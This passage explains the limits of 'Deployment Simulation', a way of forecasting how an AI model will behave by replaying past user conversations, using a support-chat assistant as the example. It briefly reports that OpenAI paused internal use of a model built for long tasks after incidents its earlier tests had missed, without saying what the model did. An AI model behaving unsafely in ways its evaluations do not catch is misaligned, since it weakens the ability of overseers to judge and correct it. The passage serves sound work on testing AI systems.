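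New abilities lead to new uses, which old conversations don't contain. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after incidents that its earlier tests had missed. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them made the model safer in use. The support company would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it let the assistant cancel subscriptions for the first time, because past customers wouldn't have asked it to do that, or not in the way they will once it can.

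Finally, Deployment Simulation can't show how users would react to the model, because it generates a single reply and stops. If the new version asks a customer for the payment date before deciding on a refund, the grader gets only that question and no decision. The company could have a simulated user continue the conversation, but simulated users are more polite and patient than real ones. In early trials at OpenAI, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials concerned ChatGPT, where a single reply is often all the user needs.

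Over time, a better assistant also changes what people ask it. Customers who used to phone about complicated refunds may start asking about them in the chat, so the failure rate could rise even though the assistant answers every old question better. GPT-5's successors were similar enough to one another that old conversations remained a fair guide, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large jump in capability.
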